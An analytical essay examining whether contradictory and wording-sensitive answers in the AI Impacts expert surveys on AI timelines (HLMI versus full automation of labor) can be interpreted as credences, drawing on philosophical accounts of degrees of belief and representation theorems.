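# Whether incoherent AI timeline answers can be read as credences

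## The survey answers that do not fit together

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring questionnaire that asks people who publish AI research to estimate when machines will be able to do human work. AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, has published results from three editions, held in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents answer with probabilities and years, so it is natural to read their answers as credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. But some of the survey's answers are inconsistent with each other, and others move by decades when AI Impacts changes only the wording of a question, which makes it hard to say what the numbers represent.

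### The survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on the 2016 edition of the survey. The organisers contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) covered the 2022 and 2023 editions. The 2022 edition had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. For 2023 the organisers widened the pool to six publication venues and got 2,778 responses. The questions were almost identical in all three editions, so the results can be compared.

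The organisers prepared the survey carefully. Katja Grace, who leads it, describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how test respondents took the questionnaire while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to respond. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that respondents received $50 and that the response rate was 15%. The organisers assigned the different versions of a question at random, so when two versions produce very different answers, the likely cause is the difference in the questions rather than in who saw them.

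The 2023 answers seem to be the latest that are public. Grace wrote on 31 October 2025 that AI Impacts had run a fourth edition of the survey in 2024 and that results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April of that year, still treats the 2023 edition as the most recent large expert survey.

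### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two forms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the stage at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

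HLMI seems to entail FAOL. Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. If a surgeon's work is one large task, the machines can do it. If it is a bundle of smaller tasks, such as diagnosing, cutting, and deciding when to stop, the machines can do each of those, and combining them is just one more task. The same goes for any other occupation, so if HLMI existed in 2047, FAOL would too. FAOL does not entail HLMI, because people do many things that are not part of any occupation, so FAOL should, if anything, come first.

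Because the instruction was about feasibility, the answers can't be reconciled by taking FAOL to mean jobs actually disappearing, which would take longer than inventing the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless describes FAOL as needing "not just capability but also economic deployment", and a respondent in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

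The entailment matters because of what it does to probabilities. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. A coherent person's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1, for instance, and such a person never finds a claim more probable than something it entails. Write H for "HLMI by year *t*" and F for "FAOL by year *t*". If H entails F, then coherence requires

P(F) ≥ P(H), for every year *t*.

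FAOL must therefore reach a 50% chance no later than HLMI does. But in the published forecasts from every edition, FAOL reaches 50% later than HLMI. These forecasts are averages of curves that the organisers fitted to the individual answers.

| Edition | Year of 50% chance of HLMI | Year of 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
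| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap has never been less than sixty years. Comparing the probabilities for a single year shows it just as plainly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original calculation on the 2023 data and found that FAOL reaches a 20% chance only in 2051. So in 2047, the combined forecast is 50% for HLMI but still below 20% for FAOL, which HLMI seems to guarantee.

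The same reversal appears when the question is about a single occupation, so the word "all" in the FAOL question can't be the whole cause. In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over the job of AI researcher. A machine that beats people at every task also beats them at AI research, so HLMI should not come before an automated AI researcher. But respondents who had taken their first degree in North America gave even odds of HLMI within 74 years and of an automated AI researcher within about 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years.

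Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they do not know what accounts for it. They say the difference looks like an effect of wording, to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event. They also point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The people answering about FAOL had just considered the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, followed by an occupation they chose themselves and expected to be among the last automated.

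The 2023 edition also allowed a less direct estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they entered it, and the organisers projected that rate forward, ignoring any acceleration. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This makes the FAOL figure look like the outlier, but a projection for one research area is not a forecast for all human work, so it is not enough to conclude that the HLMI figure is what respondents sincerely believe.

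### Two ways of asking for one curve

If respondents took HLMI and FAOL to be different things, that could explain why their answers about the two conflict. It would not explain a conflict among answers about HLMI alone, because the definition of the event stays the same word for word.

AI Impacts asked every timing question in two wordings. In the fixed-years wording, respondents saw a date and gave the probability of reaching the milestone by then. For HLMI, the dates were 10, 20 and 40 years away. In the fixed-probabilities wording, they saw a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and gave the year by which the milestone was that likely. Each respondent saw only one wording throughout the survey, to limit confusion.

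A person with definite credences about HLMI could answer in either format from a single curve showing the probability that HLMI arrives by each year, which starts near 0 today and rises over time. With the fixed-years wording, respondents are given a year and estimate the probability, while with the fixed-probabilities wording they are given a probability and estimate the year. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the wordings sample different points but are otherwise "logically equivalent", and that their respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

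In 2023, the fixed-probabilities wording gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the fixed-years wording gave 34 years. This 17-year difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 editions, when the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a change of wording that should make no difference. For example, a shopper might prefer mince labelled "75% lean" to the same mince labelled "25% fat". We can call this a framing effect without knowing how the wording produced the preference, or whether the shopper had a settled opinion of the mince beforehand.

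The fixed-years wording produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2016, the organisers found that the wording affected answers to all their prediction questions, both in the survey and in pilot studies. Adamczewski's figures for the job of retail salesperson show how large the effect can be even for a familiar, easy-to-picture milestone. Of the respondents asked for the chance of automation by 2043, about half put it at 50% or more, which places their even-odds year at 2043 or sooner. Of those asked directly for the even-odds year, about 85% named 2043 or sooner.

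There is also no obvious way to pick the better wording. In 2017, Grace and colleagues looked for guidance in the forecasting literature, where others had already documented differences between the formats. They found nothing clear on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

### The raw answers

The headline dates come from curves that the organisers fitted to the survey answers. As Adamczewski points out, respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw those curves. The median answers need no fitting, so they are better evidence of what respondents said. In the tables below, brackets show the 15th to 85th percentiles, the middle 70% of answers.

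Under the fixed-years wording, the 2023 respondents gave these probabilities:

| Time from the survey | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Within 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
| Within 40 years | 50% (10–95%) | not asked |
| Within 50 years | not asked | 10% (0–60%) |

Under the fixed-probabilities wording, they gave these numbers of years:

| Probability | HLMI | FAOL |
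|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years (2–20) | 40 years (10–100) |
| 50% | 20 years (7–50) | 70 years (20–200) |
| 90% | 50 years (15–100) | 100 years (35–500) |

Medians are the sensible summary here because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which raise the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

Both conflicts are visible without any curve fitting. In the 20-year row of the fixed-years table, the median answer is 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, but coherence would require at least 30% for FAOL. Allowing FAOL more time does not help much, since the median is 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. The fixed-probabilities answers conflict in the same way, though less than the headline dates suggest. They put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years and of FAOL at 70, a gap of 50 years, compared with 69 in the combined forecasts.

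For HLMI, the fixed-years wording doubles the wait at both probability levels. A 10% chance lies 5 years away under fixed probabilities and 10 under fixed years, and a 50% chance lies 20 years away under fixed probabilities and 40 under fixed years. The wording has less effect on FAOL at 10%, the only level where the answers can be compared. That chance lies 40 years away under fixed probabilities and 50 under fixed years, a fairly small difference at that distance. Higher levels can't be compared because the fixed-years question about FAOL went no further than fifty years, and the median respondent was still at 10% there.

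The wide ranges in the brackets show disagreement between researchers, not incoherence. If one researcher gives HLMI a 4% chance within twenty years and another gives it 75%, each may still be coherent. The medians don't show that any one person contradicted themselves either, because different people received the different questions.

### What the answers might express

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator thezvi put the abstract of the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Contradictory answers are a different problem from wrong forecasts, though the forecasts may well have been wrong too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. A mistaken forecast can still be a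 faithful report of what somebody believed. But when answers depend this much on the question, it is unclear whether respondents had the kind of belief the question asked for.

So when a researcher types "30%" into the box for HLMI within twenty years, what does the number express? There are several candidates:

- The researcher has a definite credence, and the answer is a noisy report of it, pushed off target by error and by the wording.
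- The researcher's state of belief covers a range of probabilities, and the wording influences which point in the range comes out.
- The researcher had no opinion on the matter until the question arrived, and put one together on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.
- The answer expresses an ordering ("likelier than that other thing") or an attitude ("this is coming soon"), and its exact size means little.
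- The answer expresses nothing that anyone else could use.

The same reading may not fit every respondent. A researcher who has thought for years about human-level AI may have a fairly definite credence about it, while a colleague makes up a number to finish the page. The same person might also have a credence about HLMI but none about FAOL.

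## What makes a stated probability a credence

When a researcher answers "30%" on a survey, the number expresses a judgement made in the minute or so before typing it. That judgement may rest on a credence, which is a standing state of belief that the researcher had before the survey arrived and will still have next month. A credence guides the researcher's inferences and decisions, such as whether to begin a ten-year project or what to tell a student who wants to become a translator.

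The number is good evidence about the credence only if it reports the judgement accurately and the judgement draws on the credence. The first condition can fail because people mistype, round 27 to 30 or misread questions. The second can fail because people sometimes reach a sincere judgement on the spot that has little to do with how they have acted so far or will act afterwards. A contradiction between two answers might therefore have arisen in forming or reporting the judgements, rather than in the credences. Even perfectly consistent answers might not reflect any credence.

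### A vote share reported as a probability

Sometimes the stated number is not a probability of the event. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that this lets the institute track how each person's beliefs change. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

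But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress", so the 23% was a forecast of a vote share rather than the probability of a scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the forecaster's probability that the candidate wins is not 55%. It might be 70% or 90%, and we can't tell which from the expected vote share alone.

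A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Write R for "the rapid scenario really is the best match", and suppose a panelist answers with the share of votes they expect on average:

expected share = P(R) × (share voting "rapid" if R) + (1 − P(R)) × (share voting "rapid" if not R).

A panelist whose credence in R is 5% might expect 80% of colleagues to vote "rapid" if R is true and 20% to do so if it is false. Their answer is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20, which is 23%. Another panelist, whose credence is 25%, would also answer 23% if they expected 80% to vote "rapid" if R is true and 4% if it is false. The answer is guaranteed to match the credence only if the panelist expects every colleague to vote correctly.

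Even then, the answer matches the panelist's credence only if the panelist reports an average. Bouchard imagines someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological explosion by 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. For this person, the average share voting "rapid" is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and the question would allow either answer.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, defended the original presentation in a reply to Bouchard that was not an official position of the institute. Murphy said that settling the question by a later vote lets the institute reward accurate forecasts, and agreed to add the words "best matching" to the reported result. The words are needed because a panelist who expects AI to stall completely would still have to pick "slow" as the nearest of the three. Being able to reward accuracy is a good reason to ask about votes,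 but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now give the 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid".

Even if every panelist had precise and coherent credences about AI in 2030, the 23% would not be a credence. AI Impacts, by contrast, asked for the probability that an event happens by a date. Whether its respondents had credences to report depends on what a credence is.

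### Credences as betting prices

One way to give credences a definite meaning is to tie them to bets. Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and Bruno de Finetti, in *Foresight* (1937), both measured belief by what a person is prepared to stake on it. In the simplest version, a credence is the price a person considers fair for a bet, divided by the payout. If a ticket pays $100 should HLMI arrive within twenty years and nothing otherwise, a researcher who would buy it for anything under $30 and sell it for anything over $30 has a credence of 0.3.

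This account allows a person's credences to be incoherent. If the same researcher prices a similar ticket on FAOL at $2, their credence in FAOL is 0.02. Both credences are real even though they conflict, and the conflict leaves the researcher open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The account works less well for erratic people. Someone who would pay $30 for a ticket on Monday and $8 for the same ticket on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, has no single price and so no single credence.

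Prices also depend on more than belief, which is a particular problem for bets about AI. Money might be worth much less in a world where machines do all the work. A researcher who expects $100 in that world to be worth only a third of its value today would pay about $10 for the ticket, despite having a credence of 0.3. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, mention the same difficulty for more elaborate ways of deriving credences from choices, which usually assume that a prize has the same value however things turn out.

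Rabinowicz and Eriksson raise a different problem in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. The offer of a bet can change what a person believes. A stranger who offers generous odds against HLMI by 2030, for example, may know something the other person doesn't. Whether a person accepts therefore depends on their credence after receiving the offer, which may differ from their credence before it. A survey question could similarly change a respondent's credence by prompting new thoughts.

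### Credences as the best interpretation of behaviour

Bets for money are a small part of what people do. On a broader account, a person's credences are whatever degrees of belief make the best sense of their behaviour as a whole. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, draws on the philosopher David Lewis's point that an interpreter has to make sense of how a person responds to evidence as well as what they choose.

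There may be more than one way to interpret an incoherent person's choices. An interpreter could attribute coherent credences and treat the odd choices as slips, or attribute incoherent credences and take the choices at face value. Sometimes neither interpretation fits better, and then on this account there may be no fact about which credences the person has.

Philosophers and economists have tried to make the account exact with representation theorems, which start from a person's preferences. A person's *utility* for an outcome is a number for how much they want it, and the *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the typical theorem, as Meacham and Weisberg state it, if a person's preferences obey certain constraints, then exactly one probability function and (in effect) one utility function represent that person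 as always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. One such constraint is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

In rough outline, Elliott's version of Ramsey's method derives both beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Suppose a researcher would love a sabbatical, would quite like a new laptop, and could otherwise get nothing.

1. Find a claim that the researcher thinks is as likely as not. If they don't mind whether they win the sabbatical on heads or on tails, their credence in heads must be one half.
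2. Use the coin to measure desires. If the researcher is indifferent between the laptop for certain and a coin flip between the sabbatical and nothing, the laptop lies halfway between them. Set nothing at 0 and the sabbatical at 1, and the laptop is at 0.5. Further comparisons fill in the rest of the scale.
3. Use the scale to measure other beliefs. Offer a gamble that pays the sabbatical if HLMI arrives within twenty years and nothing otherwise, and see where the researcher ranks it.

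Writing Cr for credence and U for utility, the last step gives

Cr(HLMI) = (U(gamble) − U(nothing)) / (U(sabbatical) − U(nothing)).

If the gamble ranks three tenths of the way up from nothing to the sabbatical, the credence is 0.3.

So far, nothing guarantees that the researcher's various credences fit together. Elliott points out that Ramsey secured coherence only by adding further axioms about gambles with more than two outcomes. These axioms ensure that the credences form a probability function, but the theorem covers only people who obey them, so it establishes nothing about anyone who breaks them.

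A researcher who preferred the HLMI gamble to the same gamble on FAOL would be such a person. If HLMI entails FAOL, no probability function could represent this researcher. Looser theories don't help much. Some replace the single probability function with a set of functions, or drop the rule that probabilities add up, but according to Elliott, they all still require that a claim is never more credible than what it entails. A person who gave both of the 2023 median answers, 30% for HLMI within twenty years and 2% for FAOL, would break that requirement.

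### Whether the representation describes the person

Even for people who obey all the constraints, a theorem of this kind shows only that they can be represented as expected utility maximisers with certain credences, not that they have those credences. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one.

They illustrate the gap with an example in which a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's own preferences about what to do unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem uses only his preferences, so it assigns him the same probabilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe his beliefs.

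The reply that no real mind works like that adds an assumption, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption faces a dilemma. If it is an empirical claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are related in actual people, the evidence is against it. People give in to temptations they know to be bad for them, and many who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. If the assumption is not empirical, they argue, the resulting view is uninteresting. This seems to me only partly right. If the assumption is a pure stipulation, one can define "credence" as whatever the theorem delivers, but that need not be the confidence anyone wanted to know about.

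Lyle Zynda had made a related point with arithmetic in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). If a person's preferences fit a probability function *p*, we can define a new measure of belief, *b* = 9*p* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. A credence of 0.3 becomes 3.7 and one of 0.7 becomes 7.3. The values for a claim and its denial add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so *b* is not a probability function on any scale. But *b* can produce the same preferences if the person combines beliefs with desires by a different rule, which multiplies *b* by the utility of each possible result, subtracts that utility, and adds up the answers. The total is always nine times the expected utility, so the ranking of options stays the same.

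Elliott reports that philosophers disagree about whether the adding-up rule is merely a convention of measurement. If it is, *b* and *p* express the same belief in different units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Either way, the survey answers wouldn't fit Zynda's alternative, because *b* rises whenever *p* does and so must also rank FAOL at least as high as HLMI.

The missing assumption, that the function in the theorem matches the person's actual degrees of belief, is called "Representation Accuracy". Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to accept it. Meacham and Weisberg favour a more modest approach, which treats credence as a theoretical notion that grew out of everyday talk of confidence and leaves psychologists to find out what credence is. On this approach, whether AI researchers have credences about HLMI is an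 empirical question, and their contradictory answers are part of the evidence.

### A theorem for incoherent people

Elliott agrees that existing theorems describe people far more rational than anyone alive, but sees no argument that a better theorem is impossible. His own theorem drops most of the demands for coherence. It uses only gambles with two outcomes, like the one on the sabbatical, and makes almost no use of the logical relations between the claims people are gambling on. The credences it yields are nearly unconstrained, except that credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1, and two claims that the person believes to be equivalent must have equal credences.

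In one of Elliott's examples, a person has a credence of 0.75 in P but only 0.25 in "P or Q", even though P guarantees "P or Q". Giving HLMI 30% and FAOL 2% is the same kind of error. So on Elliott's approach, a researcher who had never noticed the connection between HLMI and FAOL could really have credences of 0.3 and 0.02. Elliott also describes an optional axiom that would rule out such a pair for anyone who believes that one claim implies the other. Whether a researcher's answers are irrational or just miss the connection would then depend on what the researcher believes about the two definitions.

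Elliott also suggests that framing effects may arise as people take in a description, because each wording makes a different aspect of the outcome stand out. A doctor might react differently to "750 patients live" and "250 patients die", despite knowing that these are the same outcome in a group of 1,000. If something similar happened with the two wordings of the HLMI question, respondents could have had stable credences all along. Elliott adds that nobody knows the mechanism behind these effects.

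The theorem can also handle people who are inconsistent about a single claim. Suppose a researcher ranks one gamble on HLMI halfway between its two prizes, and another, with different prizes, only a quarter of the way from the worse prize to the better one. The first ranking implies a credence of 1/2 and the second a credence of 1/4. Elliott drops the axiom that forbids this, which he considers the least plausible one, and assigns the interval from 1/4 to 1/2. He treats the interval as a limit on what the researcher's state of belief could be, not as the state itself. The researcher may have a precise credence in the interval and apply it inconsistently, or may have no precise credence. Preferences of this kind are compatible with both a noisy report of a definite belief and a belief that covers a range, so choosing between those readings of the survey would require other evidence.

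This answers the complaint that real people are too irrational for representation theorems, but it doesn't answer the Holmes example, and Elliott doesn't think that preferences alone determine what people believe. The theorem also can't show which claims a person has credences about, because someone has to supply that list at the start. So it can't settle whether a researcher has any credence about FAOL at all.

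Elliott expects ordinary people to come close to meeting the remaining conditions when they are sober, calm and have time to reflect, though he regards this as an empirical question. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) offers another theorem for partly irrational people, and Konek explores how to build credences from comparative beliefs, such as the belief that rain is more likely than snow. Applying Elliott's method to AI researchers would require finding out which gambles they prefer, but AI Impacts collected only their stated probabilities and years.

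### Credence as a basic notion

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), reject attempts to define credences through preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across a valley is Everest but has no preference between any two outcomes, and so no inclination to bet. If the monk is possible, a person can have credences without preferences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence may be a primitive notion, one that people can understand and use without defining it in other terms, as physicists do with some basic quantities.

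On this view, people can have incoherent credences, because their actual degrees of confidence can break the laws of probability. But the view gives no set method for determining what someone's credence is. A researcher's "30%" is testimony about their own mind, to be weighed alongside what they do, what worries them, and what they say on other occasions. Two conflicting answers might mean that the researcher is incoherent or that one of the answers is a poor report of their confidence, and the view provides no general way to tell which.

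### Doubts about fine-grained credences

All these accounts are compatible with people having degrees of belief in addition to ordinary beliefs. Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Credence: A Belief-First Approach* (2020), argue that credences are a kind of ordinary belief. On their view, to have a credence of 0.3 in HLMI is to believe that HLMI has a probability of 0.3, so the number is part of what the person believes rather than a measure of how strongly they believe it.

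The view that credences are beliefs about probabilities fits a survey rather well, because a respondent who types "30%" is then stating such a belief. It also makes incoherence unremarkable. People often believe that a meeting is on Thursday and that it is on the 12th, without noticing that the 12th is a Friday. They can just as easily have beliefs about the probabilities of HLMI and FAOL that can't both be true. One objection is that a small child can be more confident of one thing than another without having any beliefs about probabilities. This matters less for people who publish machine-learning research, since they presumably do have such beliefs.

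In *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), Richard Holton doubts that ordinary people have fine-grained credences at all, because human minds are too limited to keep track of so many exact degrees and revise them together as evidence comes in. He thinks people instead treat several possibilities as live and plan with them in view. If Holton is right, a researcher may regard HLMI within twenty years as a live possibility and have nothing in mind that corresponds to 30% rather than 20% or 40%.

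The median probabilities for HLMI in the survey data are all multiples of ten, the sort of round numbers people give when they have only a rough idea. But people with exact credences round their answers too, so the round numbers are weak evidence that respondents lack exact credences.

Holton's doubts also don't remove the conflict between the HLMI and FAOL answers. A 2% chance of FAOL within twenty years nearly rules it out, while a 30% chance of HLMI means it could well happen. Even someone who thinks in terms of live possibilities rather than percentages can't consistently treat HLMI as live and dismiss FAOL if achieving HLMI would also mean achieving FAOL.

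## Whether the answers really contradict each other

Giving HLMI a 30% chance and FAOL a 2% chance within twenty years is incoherent only if the same researcher holds both probabilities, both rest on the same assumptions, and HLMI, as that researcher understands it, guarantees FAOL. Even then, someone who has never noticed the connection between HLMI and FAOL may have a good excuse for the incoherence. Each of these points is open to doubt, some more than others.

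### What respondents took the questions to mean

AI Impacts tested the questionnaire on respondents who talked their way through it. In the January 2024 preprint of the survey paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that this testing suggested two possible misreadings. People might think of an occupation as including physical work but of a task as purely mental. Or they might think FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Either misreading would remove the contradiction, because a machine that can do every mental task might still be unable to hang a door, and employers might take decades to adopt machines that could already do every job.

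The preprint doesn't report how many test respondents misread the questions in these ways. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues leave out the remark about misreading and say only that respondents may "think of these as less closely connected". The survey's other answers are better evidence of whether these answers really contradict each other.

The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated count against the idea that physical work explains the gap. When Grace and colleagues sorted them into standard job categories, computer and mathematical jobs came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and the arts, sports and media with 39. Some of these jobs need manual skill, especially surgery, but construction and repair work are not in the top five. AI researchers may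 well overrate the difficulty of work like their own. Still, if they thought manual work was the main obstacle to FAOL, more of them should have named a manual job. The job of AI researcher, which is mostly desk work, also showed the same reversal as FAOL in 2016.

It is harder to rule out that respondents were thinking of adoption, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers. Respondents who read it that way were predicting, coherently, that some employers would go on hiring people for fifty years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. But the questions about single occupations used the same definition of "fully automatable", and about half of the respondents who gave probabilities thought a retail salesperson's job had at least an even chance of meeting it by 2043. Anyone who had adoption in mind throughout must have expected shops to replace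 their staff fairly quickly and some other employers to keep human workers for generations. This is possible, since FAOL depends on the last occupation to be automated.

A third way to separate the two milestones is to read "task" as something short with a clear end, like translating a page. A head teacher also has to work out what needs doing, so a respondent might expect machines to master every task some time before they could run a school. The definition in the FAOL question discourages this reading because it refers to a whole occupation as a "task", but only the people who got that question saw the definition, and the HLMI question contained nothing similar.

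A small difference in meaning would not be enough to explain the answers, though. Write H for "HLMI within twenty years" and F for "FAOL within twenty years". If someone's credences are 0.30 in H and 0.02 in F, then

P(H and not F) ≥ 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

So this person gives at least a 28% chance to a world in which machines can do every task but not every occupation. Since they give HLMI only a 30% chance, they must be at least 93% confident that if HLMI arrives within twenty years, FAOL will not. They would have to see HLMI and FAOL as very different achievements.

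### The assumption that science continues

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The HLMI answer would therefore be a probability conditional on no disruption, while the FAOL answer would allow for disruption too. A respondent who expects a war or an economic collapse to halt research could consistently give HLMI a higher probability than FAOL.

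The size of the gap determines how likely the respondent must think disruption is. Write N for "no major disruption before the date in question". FAOL can arrive with or without disruption, so its total probability is at least the probability that it arrives without one. If H entails F, then

P(F) ≥ P(F | N) × P(N) ≥ P(H | N) × P(N),

where P(F | N) is the probability of F given N. Dividing by P(H | N) gives

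P(N) ≤ P(F) / P(H | N).

Take someone whose answers match the 2023 medians at the longest range, 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. Their credence in N can be at most 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.2, so they must think disruption at least 80% likely. The two time limits differ because of a mistake in an earlier edition, which the organisers kept so that results stayed comparable. The mistake does no harm here, because HLMI within 40 years would guarantee FAOL within 40 years and so within 50. The other median answers lead to similar results:

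| Answers compared | HLMI, if science continues | FAOL | Smallest possible chance of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years: both within 20 years | 30% | 2% | 93% |
| Fixed years: HLMI within 40 years, FAOL within 50 | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Fixed probabilities: HLMI within 20 years, FAOL within 40 | 50% | 10% | 80% |

The first row requires the highest steady risk, about 13% a year, to reach a 93% chance of disruption within twenty years.

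The disruption would also have to be very severe, far worse than a bad decade for research funding. These figures assume that the disruption rules out FAOL completely for the period in question. If FAOL still had a 5% chance after a disruption, the 80% in the second row would rise to 89%. If it still had a 10% chance, the respondent would have to be certain of disruption, and if the chance were higher than 10%, no credence in disruption could reconcile the two answers.

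The retail answers make such pessimism unlikely, because the retail question didn't tell respondents to assume that science continues either. In Adamczewski's figures, half of respondents gave shop work at least an even chance of being automated by 2043. Those respondents can't also have been 93% sure of a disruption by then, unless they expected shop work to be automated first and science to collapse soon afterwards.

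The missing instruction may explain a small part of the gap. A respondent who answered 30% for HLMI, but sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule it out, would lower that answer to 24% once they took the risk into account. A coherent answer for FAOL would then be at least 24%, which is still twelve times the median answer.

### Conflicts between groups

AI Impacts gave each respondent only one of the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 others answered about FAOL. Calling the answers incoherent could therefore mean three things: the group's combined figures break the laws of probability, a person's own credences break them, or the answers a person would have given to each question conflict, whether or not the person has settled credences behind them.

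Two groups can produce conflicting figures even when every member of both is coherent. Suppose one conference attracts optimists, who all give HLMI 30% and FAOL 40%, and another attracts sceptics, who all give HLMI 1% and FAOL 2%. Someone who asks the optimists only about HLMI and the sceptics only about FAOL will get 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Random assignment makes this explanation very unlikely for the survey. As AI Impacts points out, the people who get each question are an unbiased sample of all the respondents. If those who answered about FAOL had been asked about HLMI instead, their answers would have had much the same spread as the HLMI group's, apart from chance differences.

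Using medians can also make a coherent group look incoherent. If three researchers are each certain of the decade in which HLMI will arrive, one might choose the 2030s, another the 2040s and the third the 2050s. For each decade, two of the three give a probability of 0, so the median is 0. The three medians add up to 0, even though all three researchers are sure that HLMI will arrive in one of those decades. But using medians can't reverse the order of HLMI and FAOL. If everyone would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, the median for FAOL would be at least as high as the median for HLMI, and the same would be true at every other percentile.

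Katja Grace uses this kind of reasoning in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly bad, within 100 years. Others estimated the chance with no time limit. An extinction within 100 years is an extinction, so Grace infers that if the median answer with the time limit is 5%, the whole group would give at least 5% without it. The direct answers agree with this inference, since the median without a time limit was also 5%. By the same inference, the 30% median for HLMI within twenty years would mean that the group gives FAOL at least 30%, but the people AI Impacts asked about FAOL gave it 2%.

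### How many people would have contradicted themselves

Nobody answered both questions, but the two sets of answers show that many people would have given conflicting ones. The median answer for FAOL within twenty years was 2%, so at least half of respondents would give it a chance of 2% or less. No more than 15% would give HLMI such a low chance, because 85% of the HLMI answers were 4% or higher. Even if all of that 15% would also give FAOL 2% or less, at least 35% of respondents would give FAOL 2% or less and HLMI a higher chance, which breaks the rule that FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI.

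The same subtraction works at any threshold. Write *S*(*x*) for the share of respondents whose answer is at most *x*. Then

smallest share who would break the rule = largest value, over all *x*, of *S*(*x*) for FAOL − *S*(*x*) for HLMI.

The true share could be much larger, even 100%. But nobody could prove a higher minimum from these two sets of answers alone, because the HLMI and FAOL answers can always be paired so that only this many people give conflicting answers.

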